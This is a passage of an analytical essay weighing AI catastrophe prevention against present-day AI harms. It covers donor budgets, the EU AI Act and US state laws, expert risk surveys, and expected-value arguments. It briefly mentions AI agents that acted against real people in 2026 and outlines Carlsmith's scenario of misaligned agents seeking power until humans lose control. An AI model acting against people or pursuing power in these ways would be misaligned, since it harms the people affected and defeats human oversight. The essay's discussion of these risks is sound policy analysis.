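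Whether the priorities compete for money also depends on what donors would otherwise fund. Ford and MacArthur have long supported work on social justice. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also funds malaria prevention, farm-animal welfare and pandemic preparedness. If it stopped funding work on misaligned AI, it would probably spend more on those causes rather than on addressing biased hiring software. Its spending on AI catastrophe may therefore reduce funding for malaria prevention but not for AI ethics.

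Competition is more likely if one organisation pays for both. The clearest case is AISI, the British institute whose agents acted against real people in July 2026. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its remit included effects on society. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, said it was deeply concerned.

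But the same announcement included a new team to work on crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. So the institute stopped working on one present-day harm and started working on others. The government seems to have preferred security to fairness, which isn't quite the same as preferring future dangers to present ones.

AI companies also have to divide one budget between, say, protecting teenagers from chatbots and testing whether agents will escape. Since they don't publish the split, outsiders can't check whether one kind of work has grown at the other's expense.

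Researchers' time is limited as well, and an individual doctoral student has to choose between safety and ethics. But the growing share of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at AI conferences doesn't mean that fewer people study ethics. If a field grows from 1,000 papers to 3,000, the share on ethics could fall from 6 per cent to 4 per cent while the number doubles from 60 to 120. The new safety researchers might otherwise have worked on making models faster.

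### European law

The European Union's AI Act covers both priorities, and in 2026 they fared differently. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers since 2 August. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under an official code of practice.

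The Act's rules for high-risk systems deal mainly with present-day harms. They cover, for instance, software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Most of them were due to apply on the same day in August. But an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Job applicants rejected by biased software will therefore wait 16 months longer for these protections.

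The high-risk rules were delayed for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and businesses complained about the cost. Governments also faced many more objections to these rules than to the rules on powerful models, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of employers, banks and public bodies, while the rules on powerful models affect a few large developers. To conclude that the two priorities had competed and one had won, we would need evidence that officials gave up one set of rules to save the other.

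The Digital Omnibus also strengthened the law against one present-day harm by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect. It applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

The two priorities came closer to competing while the Act was being negotiated. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, concentrated on risky uses of AI, and legislators added rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models. The dispute took up negotiators' time and put the whole law at risk, including the older rules, but the final version contained both sets of rules.

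### American law

In the United States, the two priorities have often gained and lost together. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government. It also directed federal agencies to address discrimination, fraud and harm to workers. President Donald Trump revoked the entire order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

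In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The plan would have blocked rules on discrimination, sexual deepfakes and catastrophic risks. State attorneys general, child-safety campaigners, musicians and groups worried about catastrophe all opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, was mainly concerned about children and performers.

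People who fear catastrophe benefited a great deal from that vote, because the House's plan would have stopped California from enforcing a law it passed three months later. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is a much lower bar for catastrophe than a million deaths.

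Within weeks, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, but he vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of AI to discipline or dismiss workers. That August, Colorado had postponed the start of a broad law against discrimination by AI that it passed in 2024. As in Europe, rules affecting thousands of employers faced more obstacles than rules for a handful of AI companies.

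In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's law by name. It also recommended that any federal law overriding state AI laws exempt their rules on child safety, but it made no such exception for rules on discrimination or catastrophic risks. New York passed a law on the most powerful models the same month.

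These cases suggest that "present-day harms" is too broad a category for comparing how well laws have fared. Protecting children from chatbots has support in both parties, and Trippenbach and colleagues found it nearly as persuasive as protecting jobs. Laws against biased decisions have more opponents and less public enthusiasm. If talk of extinction were crowding out present-day harms in general, efforts to protect children should have suffered too.

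Existing law can also serve both priorities. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had begun an inquiry into the two companies that summer and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. In September 2025 the same agency had ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The commission can ask whether a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers without deciding whether a failure is an early sign of catastrophe or an ordinary defect. However, its staff can run only so many investigations at once.

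### Allies and rivals

The Senate vote of July 2025 is the best example of an alliance, whose members won without needing to agree about extinction. They also had a common opponent in the AI industry, whose investors and executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's law on powerful models. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such lobbying to prevail unless large numbers of people demand regulation, so quarrels between the two camps may matter less than how strong their opponents are.

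The AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 shows more rivalry. Three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the organisers said that other forums were already handling bias and job losses. More than 100 trade unions, charities and academics protested in an open letter that the summit had left out the communities and workers whom AI affected most. A summit has a fixed number of seats and sessions, so giving more of them to one subject leaves fewer for others. But it is harder to show that the choice of topics later prevented any law or grant.

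Some people who worry about catastrophe complain, conversely, that campaigns against biased AI have made American conservatives suspicious of the word "safety", which they associate with censorship. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't settle this, because it examines whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about immediate harms, not the reverse. The Trump administration removed the word from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, which fits the complaint but doesn't prove that the campaigns were the cause.

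The public could also come to divide along party lines over AI catastrophe. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, going from 45 per cent to 44. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), from the left-wing news site Common Dreams, quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and testing to prevent "grave harm". Growing concern among liberals makes it easier for people who fear catastrophe to work with left-wing critics of the AI companies, but it could also lose them Republican votes.

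### Where competition is real

**Attention.** Experiments and the polls of 2026 both show that warnings of catastrophe have not made the public noticeably less worried about jobs, bias or other present-day harms. The two priorities do compete for front pages, conference sessions and ministers' time, but nobody has measured how much attention this takes away from present-day harms.

**Money.** The largest charitable donors to each priority are mostly different, and few would have funded the other. Competition is most likely within a single budget, such as AISI's or an AI company's. A donor equally willing to fund either priority also has to choose between them, though most donors aren't in that position.

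Legislators have limited time, but the record doesn't show that rules against catastrophe have displaced rules against present-day harms. Broad rules on biased decisions did fall behind in Europe and Colorado, but their cost to employers and other businesses explains this better than competition from catastrophe rules does. In the American fight over state laws, the House's plan would have blocked both kinds of rules, so both priorities depended on its defeat.

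## How should a possible catastrophe be weighed against certain harm?

Governments and charities often have to choose between preventing a harm that is certain and reducing the chance of one that may never happen. AI is a hard case because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they know even less about how much any particular project would reduce that likelihood.

### What 272 experts expect

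*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 kinds of AI risk using the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

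For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions, and once assuming that companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

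| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | roughly 11% to 19% | 11% |

The range in the last row is inferred from the size of the reductions for other risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can, for example, design weapons or deceive people, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. This category therefore overlaps with misalignment, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one figure.

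The money threshold explains why unemployment is about as likely to be catastrophic as misalignment. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would come to $100 billion, even if AI made society as a whole better off. By the same reasoning, if AI were responsible for all 1.5 million office jobs missing in the United States, and each paid $70,000, the lost pay would pass the threshold within a year.

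A million deaths would be far worse than $100 billion in damage. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $11.8 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 8,500 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for deaths and financial damage may not match. They had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks were causing that much damage every year.

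The experts chose which risks they were qualified to rate, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Each expert also had to imagine what "pragmatic" precautions would be. They also disagreed on priorities. When each named up to three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

### Lower forecasts

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The best-known tournament took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave the lowest estimates, and AI specialists gave higher ones.

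Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, which excludes harms such as lost wages. But domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them more, though it comes mostly from questions about familiar kinds of events that resolve within a year or two. AI has also surprised forecasters before. In August 2021 a group of them predicted scores on four AI benchmarks, and by the following June two of the results were outside their 90 per cent confidence ranges.

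Estimates over longer periods are higher. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 10 per cent over the next century, which is close to Evan Hubinger's personal estimate for the next ten years.

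So the published numbers range from one in 10,000 to more than one in ten, for events that differ in size and date.

### Expected value

People usually compare a sure benefit with an uncertain one by *expected value*, the sum of each possible result's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is sure to save 100 lives, and another that costs the same reduces the chance of a disaster by one in a million. If the disaster would kill a million people, the second programme saves one life in expectation, and the first is a hundred times better. If it would kill all eight billion people, the second saves 8,000 lives in expectation and is eighty times better.

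The result depends on how much the second programme is assumed to lower the chance of human extinction. If the reduction is one in 80 million, the two programmes save the same number of lives in expectation. If it is one in a billion, the second programme saves only eight lives in expectation, and the first is the better choice again.

Nobody can tell these cases apart by measurement. A health charity can measure the effect of mosquito nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then comparing deaths. Researchers would need millions of worlds to detect a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk. They can measure steps along the way, as Anthropic did when it tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, but such tests don't measure how much less likely a catastrophe became.

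Analysts can instead guess what share of the risk a programme removes. Suppose it removes one ten-thousandth. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and if the risk is 0.01 per cent, it saves 80. So even if everyone accepts the guess, whether the programme saves more lives than the one that saves 100 depends on whose forecast of the risk we believe.

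When people use rough guesses to compare how much good different projects would do, the highest estimates tend to be too high because they are partly luck. The noisier the estimates, the more people should discount the highest ones. This is a good reason to discount claims about catastrophe, which rest on guesses, more heavily than results from trials of mosquito nets.

Even when a present-day harm from AI is certain, the benefit of work to reduce it is often unmeasured. Researchers can estimate how many serious crashes Waymo's cars avoid, but nobody knows how many suicides a new safeguard in ChatGPT would prevent. Uncertainty about the benefit of work to prevent a catastrophe therefore isn't always a reason to prefer work on present-day harms.

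### What the next dollar does

Extra money shouldn't always go to the bigger problem. If one problem threatens a million lives and another threatens a thousand, but an extra million dollars would save one life from the first and ten from the second, the money should go to the second until the cheap remedies there run out.

The Delphi study can't settle priorities because Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which remedies would work or what they would cost. Dangerous capabilities could top their list, but money for reducing that risk would still be poorly spent if nobody had a promising project to fund.

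Jones's model of spending to reduce AI risk assumes diminishing returns. He assumes that extinction has a 1 per cent chance, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the first year's income cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, the second by 0.125 and the third by about 0.06. Known budgets for safety research are in the tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of a year's national income, so the next million might do much more good than the average million in Jones's model. It might also do nothing, if the field lacks good ideas or people to work on them.

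### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for preventing extinction, without the concern for distant generations that many people assume it requires.

American regulators begin such an analysis with the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $118 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

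Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

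They propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and think it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.
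4. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement, though a modest one. The paper supports it by imagining an enormous number of worlds like ours and arguing that the precautions would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so we can conclude little from it about AI in particular. By the same cautious method, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in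 65,000.

Passing this test also doesn't make a programme the best use of a donor's money. If we count people everywhere, lowering the risk by 0.1 points saves five million lives in expectation, at about $80,000 each. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. To match that, the $10 billion for AI would have to lower the risk by about one in 2,500. A government that already spends millions of dollars to prevent a road death has good reason to fund the precautions, but a donor who can give anywhere needs stronger evidence.

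Jones reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 per cent of national income in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In Jones's main case, which gives no weight to future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years to reduce the risk from AI.

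That figure depends heavily on the inputs. Jones shows that spending nothing is best if

effectiveness × years × value of the lives at risk < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's national income would remove, and the value of the lives at risk is measured in years of national income. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The tournament's highest figure, 0.35 per cent, gives 1.05, which barely justifies any spending. Even that figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, not for extinction.

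Jones also ran ten million simulations with a range of inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In about two-thirds it was at least 1 per cent, or some $290 billion a year for the United States. These shares depend on the input ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

In the model, AI's arrival is a given, and the only choice is how much to spend on making it safe. Delaying AI is a different question because delay would also deprive people of AI's benefits. Jones mentions his earlier result that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI would also reduce deaths from other causes.

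### Future generations

*Longtermists* are particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well. Many argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because no one could be born afterwards. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. A programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then be as good as saving 100 lives for certain.

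When Jones counts even one future generation, the same size as the present one, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of national income.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument has implications too extreme for a democracy to accept. A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or to build sealed underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation, and voters would remove it from office. They expect that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, and would have governments fund refuges for the sake of the far future only if voters wanted them.

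Some people also reject the moral premise. Thorstad notes one philosophical view that adding happy people who would otherwise never have existed doesn't make the world better. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of future generations doesn't make it worse.

Thorstad also makes a mathematical objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He grants that future people matter but points out that a high risk of extinction also shortens the future we can expect. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk to 18 per cent raises that average to 4.1, a gain of only a tenth of a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add the same amount if the risk were 1 per cent in every century. So extreme pessimism about the risk in every century does not make reducing this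 century's risk astronomically valuable.

Longtermists reply that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century but 0.1 per cent in every later one, the same reduction adds 20 centuries. The risk could fall like this if people learned to control advanced AI and then used it to protect themselves from other dangers. Thorstad's result therefore means that longtermists need evidence that a much safer age will follow. The result doesn't affect the case based on the interests of people alive now, who gain from a safer century whatever happens in later ones.

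### How doubts about each step add up

Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking argument affect the probability of catastrophe rather than the value of the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, as Thorstad lays it out, has six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. Powerful AI agents become feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and aligned ones prove much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned agents then seek power over people, humanity loses all control, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

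If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 26 per cent. Thorstad gives no figures of his own, but his objections concern two of the steps, the difficulty of alignment and the pursuit of power. Lowering only those two to 20 per cent each would reduce the total to about 1.6 per cent.

An estimate of 1.6 per cent is far lower than many researchers fear, but it is about five times the mortality risk Jones gives for Covid-19, though spread over decades. To conclude that the danger is negligible, a critic has to be very confident that at least one step in the argument fails or doubt nearly all of them, and Thorstad does neither.

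### Tiny probabilities

Expected-value reasoning gives strange results when probabilities are tiny and stakes are huge. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

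Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning. One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But if a million projects would each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, a rule that ignores chances that small would reject them all, even though together they would remove the risk entirely. A better response is to ask what evidence supports the probability. The only evidence for the mugger's reward is his promise, whereas a small probability based on known causes, such as the chance of dying on a particular flight, should be taken at face value.

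Most of the estimates above don't make the chance of an AI catastrophe tiny, though the chance that a single grant would prevent one may be. The objection is therefore weak against a government that can fund a whole programme of precautions, and stronger against a donor who compares a sure benefit with one chance in many millions of preventing a catastrophe. It is strongest against the longtermist calculation that uses one chance in a trillion, because nobody can estimate a research grant's effect that precisely or rule out that the grant would raise the risk by the same amount.

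### Known victims and old debts

People are usually more willing to help someone they can identify than people described only by statistics. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and invited them to donate to a hunger charity. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

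This could be a bias, but some philosophers defend a related principle, that a choice should be justifiable to each affected person individually. In the earlier example, one programme saves 100 people and the other lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million. Each of the 100 will die without the first programme, whereas nobody else would forgo more than a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. On this view the 100 people come first, even though the second programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

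The principle looks harsh when risks are independent. If eight billion people each faced their own one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die, and it seems wrong to let them die because nobody knows their names. With extinction, however, either everyone dies or nobody does, so there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the second programme would make no difference to anyone. People can therefore reasonably prefer the first programme even if they care just as much about victims they can't name.

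Most work on AI's present-day harms doesn't help identifiable people either. A rule that prevents wrongful arrests will protect someone, but nobody can say whom. The principle mainly supports helping people who are already in danger, such as a ChatGPT user who is planning suicide tonight.

People like Robert Williams have a stronger claim as a matter of justice. He was owed compensation because the police had wrongfully arrested him, whether or not the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. Campaigners for present-day victims put such obligations first. Cost-benefit analysis leaves them out because it adds up gains regardless of who caused the harm.

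Justice also affects who should pay to prevent a catastrophe. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and held developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. If AI companies paid for precautions this way, the money wouldn't have to come from programmes for people AI has already harmed.

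### Choosing a mix

Some of the assumptions that decide between the two priorities are factual and others are moral.

| Question | Answer that favours preventing catastrophe | Answer that favours reducing present-day harm |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe in the coming decades? | At least a few per cent | Far below 1 per cent |
| What would the next dollar do? | Pay for promising safety work that lacks money | Pay for a proven remedy that lacks money |
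| Will the world become much safer if it survives this century? | Yes | No, similar dangers will keep coming |
| Is it a loss if future people never exist? | Yes, an enormous one | No, or only a small one |
| Can tiny reductions in many people's risk outweigh a few certain deaths? | Yes | No |
| Has the spender harmed anyone with AI? | No | Yes, and it hasn't repaired the harm |

Someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks safety research achieves nothing should give to other causes. Even a person who cares only about people alive today may still give priority to preventing a catastrophe if the risk is a few per cent and cheap precautions would reduce it.

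A large spender usually does best by funding work on both present-day harms and catastrophe, because returns fall as the best opportunities in each field run out. Suppose a government has $50 million to spend in grants of $10 million. Successive grants to reduce present-day harms would save 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 lives. Successive grants to prevent catastrophe would save 90, 50, 30, 20 and 10 lives in expectation. The best plan is three grants for present-day harms and two for preventing catastrophe, which would save 380 lives in expectation. Spending everything on present-day harms would save 300, and spending everything on preventing catastrophe would save 200 in expectation.

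A small donor's $100 doesn't use up the best opportunities in either field, so a donor who wants only to save the most lives in expectation should give all of it to whichever field looks better, even if the choice is close. Other donors might split their money because they are unsure whether future generations count and don't want to commit all their money to one answer, or because they want to be fairly sure of helping someone.

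Splitting money between the two problems is a mistake if spending on one of them would achieve nothing. In a third of Jones's simulations, even the first dollar spent on reducing the risk of extinction was wasted. Money would also be wasted on a programme against biased software that didn't make any decision fairer, however certain the bias was.
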